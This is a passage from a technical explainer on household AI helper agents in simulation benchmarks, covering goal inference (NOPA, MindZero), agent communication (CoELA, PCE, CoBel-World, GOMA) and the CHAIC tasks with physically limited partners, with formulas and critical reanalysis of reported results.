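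| Stock the fridge | Three to seven objects, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three servings, each with a salmon, an apple and a dessert; cupcakes or puddings; kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

A goal for the dishwasher or the fridge specifies only how many objects of each kind to put in. With four kinds, there are (N + 1)(N + 2)(N + 3)/6 mixes of N objects. For three to seven objects, this gives 20, 35, 56, 84 and 120 mixes, which add up to 315. The total for all five chores is 12 + 315 + 315 + 18 + 1 = 661.

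A single action can rule out most of these goals. In one of Puig and colleagues' examples, the main agent's goal is to set the kitchen table for three, and it takes a fork out of the dishwasher. Of the 661 goals, 217 need at least one fork, but 205 of these involve loading the dishwasher, and an agent with such a goal would have left the fork where it was. That leaves the 12 ways to set a table. Six remain after the agent walks to the kitchen table. After it fetches a third fork, two remain, and they differ in the kind of glass.

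The goal becomes clear more slowly when the task is loading the dishwasher. After the main agent has put in three forks, 70 of the 315 goals are still possible. These range from three forks alone to three forks and any four other objects. At that point the helper knows that objects go in the dishwasher, but not what else to bring or when to stop.

### How NOPA narrows the list

Planning for all 661 goals after every action would be too slow, so NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance) plans for only 20 at a time, which would take about one second:

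1. A neural network compares the home now with the home at the start and proposes 20 goals, some of which may be the same.
2. For each proposal, the main agent's own planner predicts that agent's next 15 steps. A goal and its predicted plan together form a particle.
3. When the main agent acts, NOPA drops every particle whose plan doesn't contain that action.
4. When no particles are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new goals based on the current state of the home.

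Counting the remaining particles approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose ten particles have a table-setting goal and ten have a dishwasher goal, and the main agent walks to a cabinet. If eight of the table plans and two of the dishwasher plans include this walk, those ten particles remain, and NOPA gives setting the table a probability of 80%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for equal priors and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2.

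One unexpected action can eliminate a particle with the true goal. But the planner relies partly on random sampling, so particles with the same goal can have different plans, and some of those plans may include the action. If every particle with that goal is eliminated, the network can propose the goal again in the next round.

The network uses only the first and current states of the home, not the steps in between. Puig and colleagues trained it on episodes in which the main agent works alone. With a helper, the state of the home changes in a different order, and a network that had learned the usual order might not work well.

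In the kitchen table example, NOPA drops proposals with apples and salmon at step 2, when the main agent heads for the dishwasher. The main agent takes a fork at step 8. At step 9 the helper makes its first move, towards a plate, because every way of setting a table needs at least one. The helper hasn't yet inferred which table to use, but the main agent walks to the kitchen table at step 10, before the helper has to decide.

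### Deciding what to do next

The helper needs a way to compare a likely but slow subgoal with a doubtful one that is quick to reach. NOPA considers every relation between objects that appears in a proposed goal or a predicted plan, such as a plate being on the kitchen table or in the main agent's hand. It also considers the relations that held at the start, so the helper can put things back. It gives each relation e a value and pursues the one with the highest:

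V(e) = w_r · p(e) · max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c · L_H(e) − w_m · ΔD(e)

- p(e) is the share of particles in which e appears.
- L_M(e) is the number of steps the main agent would need to bring about e. NOPA takes the lowest number from the predicted plans. If e appears only in the final goals, it uses 100.
- L_H(e) is the number of steps the helper would need.
- ΔD(e) is how much further the home would be from its starting state once the helper has reached e.
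- w_r, w_c and w_m are weights, which Puig and colleagues set to 1, 1 and 5.

Suppose the helper is standing next to a plate and could put it on the kitchen table in four steps: one to grab it, two to walk and one to put it down. The main agent would need 15 steps to do the same. The helper could also hand the plate to the main agent in three steps, while the main agent would need 12 to pick up a plate itself. For both examples, suppose D is the number of objects that are out of place.

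| Option | p | L_M | L_H | ΔD | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on the kitchen table, when all particles agree | 1 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 11 − 4 − 5 = 2 |
| Plate on the kitchen table, when half the particles favor the coffee table | 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 − 4 − 5 = −3.5 |
| Plate in the main agent's hand | 1 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 9 − 3 − 5 = 1 |
| Leave an object where it started | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

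The helper should put the plate on the right table if it knows which one that is; otherwise, handing over the plate is better than guessing. The last row is the option to wait. Leaving an object where it is takes no steps and changes nothing, so its value is zero, and the helper acts only when another option has a positive value.

The same formula leads the helper to tidy up. Suppose it is holding a fork that nobody needs and could return it in three steps. Returning the fork saves no time and the steps subtract 3, but having one fewer object out of place adds 5. The total is 2, so the helper puts the fork back. If this took more than five steps, the total would be negative.

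Because predictions stop after 15 steps, L_M jumps to 100 if none of the predicted plans puts a plate on the kitchen table by then. The doubtful option listed in the table would then be worth 0.5 × 96 − 4 − 5 = 39, far more than handing over the plate. It would be worthwhile even if only two of the 20 particles supported it, or at least seven if the delivery took 20 steps. If the released code follows the published algorithm, the helper therefore takes bigger risks on things it expects to happen later. This is partly reasonable, since there is more time to correct a mistake, but a jump from 15 to 100 is hard to justify.

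The formula also has no term for the steps the main agent loses when the helper is wrong. If the helper takes the nearest wine glass to the wrong table, the main agent may have to walk further than it would have alone. The formula doesn't compare acting now with waiting a few steps for better evidence, either. A planner for the full assistance problem would consider both, but would need much more computation. NOPA instead relies on choosing again at every step, so the helper can abandon a bad choice partway through.

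### What NOPA's results show about uncertainty

An oracle helper, which knew the true goal, achieved a speedup of 1.29. At that rate, a chore that takes the main agent 100 steps alone takes 44 with help, less than half as many. The helper may have started closer to some of the objects, and averaging the speedups gives extra weight to episodes in which help made a large difference.

NOPA achieved a higher speedup than every other helper that wasn't told the true goal. One of those helpers used the same network but acted only on the most probable goal, as the planner-based helper in the original benchmark did. Considering several goals helped most when Puig and colleagues trained the network on only 300 episodes instead of 6,000. A network with less training makes more mistakes, so acting only on its top prediction is riskier.

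Another helper used NOPA's goal inference but made a full plan for each possible goal and took the most common first action. Its lower speedup suggests that helpers should compare subgoals rather than single actions. Twenty plans may all include fetching a plate but fetch objects in different orders, so counting first actions can miss the subgoal they share.

Puig and colleagues also tested a helper based on empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can bring about. An empowerment-based assistant tries to keep as many goals as possible within the person's reach, for instance by clearing a doorway, without inferring what the person wants. Their household version sampled 20 goals at random at every step and pursued the intermediate state that most of them shared. It gave little speedup, although earlier work had found empowerment useful in other settings.

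This version may have been a weak test of the idea. If the helper gave all 661 goals equal weight, 95% of its samples would involve the dishwasher or the fridge, so it would rarely help set a table. The helper also could not create many new options, because both agents could already see everything. In a home where the person has to search, opening cabinets is useful for almost any goal, so empowerment might do better there.

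The researchers then removed parts of NOPA to find out how much each contributed:

- **Random proposals.** Without the trained network, goal inference became much less accurate. If all 661 goals are equally likely, 20 random proposals include the true one only 3% of the time.
- **No inverse planning.** Speedup dropped significantly because NOPA no longer rejected goals that didn't fit the main agent's actions, and its guesses took much longer to become accurate.
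- **No returning of objects.** With w_m set to zero, speedup dropped only slightly, but the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

Speedup, the benchmark's main score, therefore gives little reason on its own to prefer the version of the helper that puts the forks back.

### Training a language model without known goals

NOPA's network learns from episodes with known goals, which are easy to produce in a simulator but hard to collect in real homes. *MindZero* (2026) keeps Puig and colleagues' method for choosing the helper's actions but replaces the network with a small language model that learns from observed behaviour alone.

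At each step, the model receives a text description of the home and of what the main agent has done so far. It writes down ten possible goals, each with a probability. During training, it gives 32 such answers to every prompt, and the training method shifts it towards the answers with the highest reward:

R = Σ qᵢ · log(P(actions | goalᵢ) · P(goalᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The first sum is high when the model gives high probability to goals that are plausible and would explain the main agent's actions. The second part is the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

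The drawer example from the Watch stage shows why the reward needs both parts. After the main agent left the forks in the drawer, the likelihood times the prior was 0.24 for plates and a wine glass on the table, 0.05 for plates and forks on the table, and 0.16 for plates and a wine glass in the dishwasher. The table compares three answers, using natural logarithms.

| Probabilities in the answer | Reward | Reward without entropy |
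|---|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.11 and 0.36, as in Bayes' rule | −0.80 | −1.75 |
| One third each | −0.99 | −2.09 |
| 1 for the first goal and 0 for the others | −1.43 | −1.43 |

For any given list of goals, the full reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the model would do best by putting all the probability on one goal, even when the evidence is weak. But an answer that lists the first goal twice, with a probability of one half each, would earn −0.73, more than any answer in the table. The training code would have to merge identical goals to prevent this.

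In the household test, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates how well a goal explains the actions and how plausible the goal is. The plausibility estimate prevents another shortcut, which is to propose a goal that includes every object in the home. Such a goal would explain almost anything the main agent picks up, but few people would have it. Because a language model is the judge, the reward also doesn't depend on the main agent's own planner, which removes part of the circularity in NOPA's goal inference.

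The training data consisted of only 20 episodes, with 968 steps in total. The table shows the speedups on Online Watch-And-Help as percentages.

| Source of the helper's goals | Speedup | Steps for a chore that takes 100 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | 102 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after MindZero training | 17.4% | 85 |
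| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 85 |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% | 84 |

After training, Qwen3-4B gave better help than Qwen3-235B, the much larger model that had judged its answers, and used less than a fifth of the computation. The larger model may be better at judging whether a goal fits than at coming up with goals. The large models had to answer without reasoning first, because a helper has to keep up with the person.

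Training helped Llama 3.2 3B less, improving it only from 2.3% to 4.3%. The model could not write goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They suspect that it picked up the answers' poor quality along with their format.

A model that answers questions about goals well doesn't necessarily help well. GPT-5.2 scored 10.5 percentage points higher than Qwen3-235B on MMToM-QA but gave less help here. Among the models trained with MindZero, Qwen3-4B had the lowest score on the questions but the highest speedup. Answering a question requires only one decision, while a helper has to keep its guesses reasonably stable from one step to the next.

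*MindZero* includes a simpler test in a 10 × 10 grid, where a simulated person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other. Helpers using GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup. Their predictions of the person's goal kept changing, so they kept turning around and didn't pick up anything before the person had finished. The trained models reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%. However, their prompt included the rule that the person always goes to the nearer object first, while the untrained models had a less specific prompt, so some of the gap may come from the extra information.

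The household researchers also removed parts of MindZero's training for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the plausibility estimate | 17.0% |
| With only one goal per answer | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

This supports Puig and colleagues' finding that a helper should consider several goals, but doing so is only useful if the helper assigns them sensible probabilities. The version without the entropy term also listed several goals but did worse than the single-goal version, probably because it became too confident too early.

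### Can the two sets of scores be compared?

NOPA's oracle, a helper that knew the goal, achieved a speedup of 129%, and MindZero's best model, Qwen3-4B, achieved 19.1%. Both papers use the same speedup formula and benchmark name, but these results don't show that MindZero helps less than NOPA. Puig and colleagues show NOPA's own speedup only in a chart, without a number, and *MindZero* includes neither an oracle nor the complete NOPA method. If the oracle's speedup were the same in both tests, Qwen3-4B would reach about 15% of it, but the tests differ in several ways.

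| | NOPA | MindZero |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | 100 | 16 |
| Kinds of chore in the test | Five | Four, without snacks |
| Training episodes | 6,000 or 300, with known goals | 20, without known goals |
| Information about the chores | None, apart from the training data | A list of five kinds, and the fact that all objects go to the same place |
| Goals considered at a time | 20 | 10 |
| Oracle's speedup | 129% | Not reported |

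MindZero's prompt narrows the problem considerably. It lists 11 kinds of object and five destinations, which can form 55 pairs, while NOPA's network distinguishes 136 kinds of predicate. But NOPA's network could learn from its training data which predicates matter, so the list partly makes up for MindZero's lack of goal labels and is not simply an advantage.

It is also unclear whether the agents can see the same things in both tests. Puig and colleagues make the whole home visible to both agents. *MindZero* describes the household test as partially observable, but its sample prompt lists the contents of every room, including what is inside the fridge and the microwave, so the model that infers the goal seems to have full information. If the main agent has to search in this version, it would take longer to do the chores alone, which would give the helper more time to be useful. But the main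 agent's movements would also reveal less about its goal, so the speedup could be larger or smaller.

The main text of *MindZero* describes the training and test apartments as different, but its appendix lists apartment 3 in both groups. This could be a typing error. If it isn't, half of the test apartments were also used in training, and the results are weaker evidence that the method works in new homes.

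With 16 episodes, even comparisons within *MindZero* are uncertain when the scores are close. The trained Qwen3-4B is 1.4 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, and a 23-point change in one episode's speedup could reverse their order. The improvement from 2.3% to 19.1% is much less likely to be due to chance, especially since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved by a similar amount.

Another possible approach to this benchmark is inverse planning with a language model, as in AutoToM. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM can infer goals while an agent is acting, as well as answer questions afterwards. *MindZero* left it out of the assistance tests because it was too slow for real-time use. But the simulator waits for the helper's next command, so the researchers could still have measured how much AutoToM helps when time is not limited. This would show how much accuracy, if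 any, the faster models give up.

Researchers could compare NOPA and MindZero fairly on an existing benchmark, Puig and colleagues' 100 test episodes. Both systems use the same method for choosing subgoals, so they could run that method once with goals from NOPA's inference and once with goals from MindZero's trained language model. Researchers would need to keep visibility the same and include an oracle. They could also run the language model with and without the list of chores to find out how much of its speedup depends on the list.

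## Helpers that communicate

The helpers described so far cannot send messages to tell their partner what they have found. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues added messaging to Watch-And-Help to create Communicative Watch-And-Help. It has ten test episodes, two for each of five chores, and each goal has three to five parts to complete within 250 steps. An agent can send up to 500 characters at once, but sending a message takes one step, the same as opening a cupboard.

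Both agents know the full goal from the start, such as putting wine, juice, an apple, a pancake and a pound cake on the kitchen table. The test therefore measures coordination rather than goal inference, as in ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport. Each agent still has to guess what its partner will do next.

A message is worth sending if it makes the last delivery happen sooner, because that delivery ends the episode. Suppose one agent has seen the wine glass in one of four closed cabinets, and its partner is about to search them. The partner would open 2.5 cabinets on average, but only one if it knew where to look. A message that takes one step therefore saves an average of 1.5 openings and the walking in between. The same message would be a mistake if the sender were carrying the last plate to the table and the partner had enough time to find and deliver the glass before the plate arrived,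 because sending it would delay the plate.

### One decision by CoELA

Zhang and colleagues' agent, CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent), uses a language model both to write messages and to choose actions. In one of their examples, an agent working on the goal above has just checked four kitchen cabinets. Its next decision has five stages:

1. **Perceive.** The agent sees an apple, the kitchen table and nine containers it has not checked. Its partner is also in the kitchen, holding another apple.
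2. **Update memory.** It adds this to what it already knows, including an unchecked bathroom cabinet and two unexplored rooms. The memory also holds recent actions and messages, such as the partner's plan to check the bathroom and bedroom next.
3. **Draft a message.** The language model writes a message asking the partner to put its apple on the table and check the bedroom.
4. **Choose.** The model receives a list of 14 options: sending the draft, exploring either room, checking any of the ten containers, or picking up the apple. It chooses to check the next kitchen cabinet.
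5. **Execute.** Ordinary code finds the shortest path and turns the choice into commands for walking and opening.

Drafting a message takes computing time, but it uses up a step only if the agent sends it. Sending the message here would have achieved little, since the partner already had an apple for the table and had said it would check the bedroom.

### What CoELA gained

The table shows steps in Communicative Watch-And-Help, where lower is better, and transport rates in the ThreeDWorld test, where higher is better. CoELA ran on GPT-4, the leading model in 2023.

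| Agents | Steps, scene graph | Steps, camera images | Transport rate, learned recognition | Transport rate, true masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 111 | 141 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Two planners | 75 | 103 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Planner and CoELA | 59 | 94 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Two CoELAs | 57 | 92 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

When the agents had the scene graph, replacing one of the two planners with CoELA saved 16 steps, and replacing the other as well saved only two more. The researchers ran each CoELA condition once because of the cost, and the planners five times, so the further two-step saving could easily be chance.

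Much of the 16-step gain probably didn't come from conversation. The planner can read only messages in fixed formats, which Zhang and colleagues designed for reporting a delivery, a new subgoal or the contents of a room, so it probably couldn't use CoELA's free-form messages. When the researchers switched off communication between AI agents, performance did not drop significantly, but removing CoELA's memory nearly doubled the number of steps. Messages mattered more when a person played one of the agents.

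Zhang and colleagues explain the small effect by the difficulty of communicating well when every message costs time. They did find useful exchanges. In one, an agent with a full container asked its partner to collect an object it had found. In another, an agent proposed to take the kitchen, and its partner, who was already there, suggested a better split. But CoELA also made several kinds of mistake:

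- It told its partner to put a burger into a container while the partner was already doing so. CoELA chooses among whole plans and had no information about the movements that carry them out.
- It miscounted the objects still to be delivered, and sometimes misunderstood the rules in its prompt.
- It proposed search plans that sounded sensible but involved long walks, because its prompt left out distances.

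The agents never argued back and forth. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because language models are trained to follow instructions, and they note that this readiness to agree could be a weakness with a malicious partner.

The conversations also depended on the language model. With Llama 2, an open model, two CoELAs that used learned object recognition delivered only 53% of the objects. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 572 examples of good communication and reasoning, hand-picked from GPT-4's runs. This raised the rate to 70%, almost the same as GPT-4's.

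### Later agents on the same benchmarks

Several later systems gave the agents more to discuss. In CaPo, they agree on a joint plan before starting and revise it together as they progress. CoTS has them explore several joint plans in a search tree. REVECA uses messages mainly to check whether the partner's actions have made a plan pointless. COMBO instead simulates the outcomes of joint actions with a learned model of the world.

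Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, reran four of these systems alongside their own, PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator). All five used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| System | Steps, Communicative Watch-And-Help | Messages | Transport rate, ThreeDWorld | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 0.81 | 43.8 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 0.63 | 13.3 |
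| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 0.73 | 70.8 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 0.75 | 108.9 |

The best system sent the fewest messages on both benchmarks, but message count alone doesn't explain the ranking. In the ThreeDWorld test, CoELA sent far fewer messages than CaPo or CoTS but delivered the least.

PCE treats a message as one more action that has to earn its cost. Its language model first reasons freely about what to do. A second stage picks out the assumptions in that reasoning, such as "the cupcake is in the living room", and arranges them in a tree. Each path through the tree is a scenario that ends in an action. The last stage gives each path a score:

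score = likelihood of the scenario × gain if it is true − cost of the action

The penalty subtracted from an action's score depends on the distance for a walk and on the length for a message. As a made-up example, suppose the living room has a 60% chance of containing the cupcake, finding it there is worth 0.9, and the penalty for the walk is 0.3. Exploring the room then scores 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.24. Suppose also that the partner has a 50% chance of knowing where the cupcake is, an answer is worth 0.7, and the penalty for the question is 0.05. Asking then scores 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.30, so the agent asks. If the partner had only just started searching and the chance were 10%, asking would score 0.02 and the agent would walk instead.

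A language model makes rough estimates of the likelihoods and gains. On a five-point scale, its scores differed from human experts' by 0.9 to 1.1 points on average. Seo and colleagues call this strong alignment, but always answering "3" would have given an average error of 1.2 if the experts had used all five points equally often.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, also tried to make agents talk less. In their system, CoBel-World, each agent keeps a record of what it believes and what it thinks its partner believes, such as that the apple is in the bedroom. The language model uses this record to predict the partner's plan. The agent sends a message if the two plans conflict or if one agent has information the other lacks. The table shows average steps in Communicative Watch-And-Help with scene graphs, over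 three trials.

| Agents | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CoELAs | 71.3 | 70.2 | 60.5 |
| Two CaPo agents | 72.8 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Two CoBel-World agents | 65.1 | 55.7 | 52.3 |

Three of the nine language-model pairs did worse than two planners without a language model, a method from 2020 that took 68.9 steps. Results were also mixed in ThreeDWorld, where two planners delivered 76% of the objects, CoELA delivered 63% to 81% depending on its model, and CoBel-World delivered 80% to 85%.

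Most of these tests replace both agents at once, so they measure how well the pair performs but not how much one helper adds. Wang and colleagues also tested a mixed pair in ThreeDWorld, which is closer to the situation of a helper that cannot choose its partner. Two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, a CoELA agent with a CoBel-World partner delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from replacing one agent.

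Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Two Watch-And-Help planners took 75 steps in Zhang and colleagues' test and 68.9 in Wang and colleagues', and Seo and colleagues report 64.9 for the same kind of planner, so the set-up alone can account for a difference of ten steps. The ThreeDWorld rates are also hard to compare. Two planners score about 0.75 in the later papers, as they did in 2023 with true object masks, so the later results should probably be compared with the 0.85 CoELA scored with those masks rather than the 0.71 it scored without them. If so, the published rates have barely risen since 2023, although PCE reached 0.88 with a much smaller model than GPT-4.

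### Talking or planning?

Seo and colleagues separate the two most clearly. They ran PCE without messages, and also ran a version that asked its partner everything useful before each physical action.

| Version of PCE | Steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages when they score highest | 42.8 | 1.7 |
| No messages | 45.4 | 0 |
| Messages before actions | 46.7 | 4.8 |

CoELA took 60.4 steps in the same tests, so PCE was 17.6 steps faster. The silent version of PCE was 15 steps faster than CoELA, so talking accounts for the other 2.6 steps, or 15% of the gain. CoELA spent some of the 15 steps on its ten messages. The rest must come from PCE's better decisions about where to go and what to pick up.

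Even the 2.6-step benefit is uncertain. PCE normally keeps the last three messages in memory. When the researchers changed this to two or four, the average rose to 49.5 and 49.7 steps, worse than with no messages. A real benefit from talking should not depend so heavily on remembering exactly three messages, so the default setting may have done well on these ten tasks by chance.

CaPo is further evidence that more conversation doesn't mean better coordination. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, its agents wrote about 11,300 tokens (word fragments) of messages per episode, more than eleven times as many as CoELA's, yet the two systems finished within one step of each other. CoBel-World wrote about 300 tokens and was faster than both. Removing its predictions about the partner raised its average from 52 steps to 68. This change affected both its planning and its choice of messages, so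 the slowdown can't be attributed to either alone.

PARTNR-Dialog, a larger test introduced in *LLawCo*, supports the same conclusion. It adds messages to a set of household tasks with 1,000 validation episodes. The table shows the share of tasks completed. The silent agents use the same language models and choose their next action from similar information.

| Language model | Silent agents | CoELA | LLawCo |
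|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 73% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 59% | 42% | 61% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 64% | 62% | 74% |

With every model tested, CoELA completed fewer tasks than the silent agents. In one failure in the new system's training data, an agent repeatedly asked its partner to put objects on the table instead of picking any up itself.

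LLawCo agents study such failures and summarise them as up to five rules, or "laws", such as keeping accurate track of where objects are. The researchers then fine-tune the model on successful episodes that follow the laws. After this training, three of the four models beat the silent agents, but the silent agents were not trained. A comparison with trained silent agents would show how much of the gain comes from communication.

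The laws give designers a simple way to control how much an agent talks. In one ThreeDWorld situation, the model chose to send a message in 55% of 100 queries without laws and in 92% with them. Replacing the law "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action" lowered the rate to 19%.

The planning gains may come from common sense about homes. Unlike the original planner, a language model predicts that apples will be in the kitchen. This can save time even if the agents don't communicate.

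### The price of a message and tasks that need two

All these results depend on how much time the designers assign to a message. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* that a full step is too long, because sending a short text takes far less time than moving an object. In their version of Communicative Watch-And-Help, a message takes one second per 2,500 characters, so the old maximum of 500 characters takes 0.2 seconds. The sender still can't start a new physical action in the same step.

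This way of counting messages makes sense for two robots on a network, but a person would need about half a minute to hear 500 characters read aloud and might have to stop working to listen. A benchmark for helpers should probably also count the listener's time, which none of these tests do.

Cai and colleagues also changed the chores to give agents a stronger reason to talk. In their benchmark, HiddenCoop, some kinds of object take two agents to carry, and the agents discover which ones only by trying to pick them up. An agent that finds one has to get its partner to come. Each chore has an ordinary version in which one agent can carry any object.

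With GPT-4o mini, all five systems completed at least 99% of the ordinary Watch-And-Help chores within 200 simulated seconds. On the joint versions, which needed two agents, the researchers' own system completed 99%, CoELA 84%, PCE 76%, REVECA 68% and CoTS 43%. CoELA was slower than PCE on ordinary chores but completed more of the joint ones, perhaps because its frequent messages help when agents have to meet. In the ThreeDWorld version, however, CoELA completed 25% of the joint tasks and PCE 46%. That version has only 24 joint tasks, and each system attempted them once.

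The winning system, DPGP, does most of its planning by explicit calculation. The language model only rates how plausible each kind of place is, from 0 to 4, and each extra point doubles the weight. If it rates kitchen cabinets 4, fridges 2 and bathroom cabinets 0 as places for a wine glass, the weights are 16, 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 76%, 19% and 5%. If there are four kitchen cabinets, each gets 19%. The agents update these numbers as they search and share what they find. A search algorithm then compares joint plans across many sampled versions of the home.

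Cai and colleagues also tested a version that guessed one location for each missing object instead of keeping probabilities. Both versions completed every chore within 600 seconds, but the guessing version took 134 seconds on average, compared with 95 for the full version. The time saved comes from planning under uncertainty. DPGP also used about 7,000 language-model tokens per episode in the Watch-And-Help version, compared with 112,000 for PCE.

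### Talking when the goal is hidden

Messages should be more useful to a helper that does not know the whole goal, because the person can reveal part of it. But a request rarely states everything the person wants. Someone who has put two plates on the kitchen table and asks for help finding a fork probably wants more than one fork put on that table.

An assistant can combine such evidence by extending inverse planning to words:

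P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), the assistant from the first section that also learns from a person's silence, works this way. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to give an instruction if they had a particular plan. In the example, the request alone would also fit loading the dishwasher, but the plates on the table make that unlikely. CLIPS uses language only from the person to the assistant.

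In *GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment), Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024) built a helper that also decides when to speak. The helper infers the person's goal from their actions and messages, and keeps several guesses about what they believe. It then considers sharing a fact it is sure of or asking about something the person may know.

To value a fact, the helper runs a planner twice, once with what it thinks the person believes now and once with the fact added. If the two plans are the same, the fact doesn't matter for the goal. The value of sharing is:

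value = KL(person's plan after hearing it ‖ person's plan before) − C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and C is the penalty for sending a message. To value a question, the helper compares its plans with and without the answer it expects. Silence has a value of zero, so the helper speaks only if some message has a positive value.

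Suppose the helper has seen a water glass in a cabinet, and the person will certainly go there once told. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that the person would have gone there without being told. The table uses a made-up cost of 0.5.

| What the helper could share | p | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the water glass is, when the person would pick one of four cabinets at random | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.89 |
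| The same, when the person is almost sure to look there | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| The same, when the person is almost sure it is elsewhere | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.41 |
| Where a wine glass is, when the person doesn't need one | – | 0 | −0.50 |

The helper therefore corrects false beliefs first and leaves out irrelevant facts, even when it is certain of them. But the formula measures how much a message changes the plan without counting the steps it saves, so redirecting the person to the cabinet next to the one they were about to open can have the same value as saving them a walk to another room.

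Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in 25 VirtualHome scenarios, each run three times, with the Watch-And-Help planner playing the person. This scripted partner asked for help with part of its goal and answered questions. With GOMA's help, it finished in 20.1 steps on average. The speedup was 0.56, which means a chore that takes 100 steps alone would take about 64. GOMA did significantly better than a silent helper, a helper that shared random facts about objects, and CoELA. In the silent condition, the partner sent no messages either, so part of GOMA's advantage over the silent helper may come from the partner's request rather than from GOMA's messages.

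The random helper sent 5.4 messages per episode. Most were irrelevant, but with the scripted partner, which keeps processing messages however many are irrelevant, enough were useful for the helper to do slightly better than one that sent none. CoELA sent 3.0 messages, nearly all about its own part of the chore. When the partner asked CoELA to find a fork, it later reported where it had found one but didn't mention other objects it had seen that the partner still needed.

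A second test, based on the cooking game Overcooked, better isolates the value of communication because every helper used the same action planner. The two cooks worked in separate rooms and had to finish their hot dishes at about the same time. The score penalized steps, messages and food that went cold.

| Helper | Total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.1 |
| No messages | 65.1 |
| A report after every subgoal, and regular questions | 72.0 |

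GOMA's steps and penalty add up to 54.6, and the rest of its total cost comes from about 3.5 messages per episode. These messages reduced the total cost by 11% compared with sending none, while the fixed schedule of reports and questions raised it by 11%.

The newer systems, from CoBel-World to DPGP, all start with a known goal, so their small gains from talking are weak evidence of how useful talking is to a helper that has to find out what someone wants. GOMA's comparison with CoELA is from 2024, and a current language model might well mention the water glass when someone asks for a fork. Testing this would require scenarios like GOMA's, in which the person leaves part of the goal unsaid.

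## Helping a person with physical limits

Most of the helpers described so far assume that the main agent can do everything they can. If it can't, a helper may know the goal and still divide the work badly. Suppose a child wants an orange from a high shelf and a banana from the table. A helper that fetches the banana because it is closer leaves the child to struggle with the orange. In CHAIC, which Du and colleagues built on ThreeDWorld, the helper has to work out what the main agent wants and what the main agent can't do. The helper has only the colour and depth images from its own camera, its own position and a record of what it is holding.

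### Four partners and eight tasks

The scripted partner comes in four versions with physical limits:

- The **child** is 1.2 metres tall, can reach up to 1.5 metres and may break fragile objects.
- The **wheelchair user** can reach objects between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the floor and can't get past obstacles such as a couch.
- The **person with a bicycle** moves slowly and has to park the bike before picking anything up. A child comes along and may run away.
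- The **frail person** has a sixth of the helper's strength, but the two can lift heavy furniture together.

| Task | Partner | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Person without limits | Nothing extra; this is the comparison case |
| High targets | Child | Target objects are in high places |
| High containers | Child | Containers are in high places |
| High goal location | Child | Objects have to go to a high place |
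| Low targets | Wheelchair user | Target objects are on the floor |
| Obstacles | Wheelchair user | Obstacles block the way between most rooms |
| Shopping | Person with a bicycle | The objects are in six shops, and the child may run away |
| Moving house | Frail person | Five pieces of furniture have to go onto a truck |

Each task has 12 test episodes, and the main score is again the transport rate. Indoor tasks have about ten targets, including every object of one type, such as fruit, and one random object of another type. A helper that sees its partner pick up an apple can guess that the grapes are targets too, but it can't guess the random object.

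A partner that attempts something beyond its limits may still succeed. The probability is

P(success) = exp(−δ/α) / β

where δ is the amount by which the action exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. Du and colleagues don't give their values, so take α = 0.3 metres and β = 2 as an example. If the orange is at a height of 1.8 metres, it is 0.3 metres out of the child's reach, and the probability is exp(−1)/2 = 0.18. The child would need between five and six attempts on average. At 2.1 metres the probability falls to 0.07, or about 15 attempts. If an action exceeds two limits, the simulator multiplies the two probabilities.

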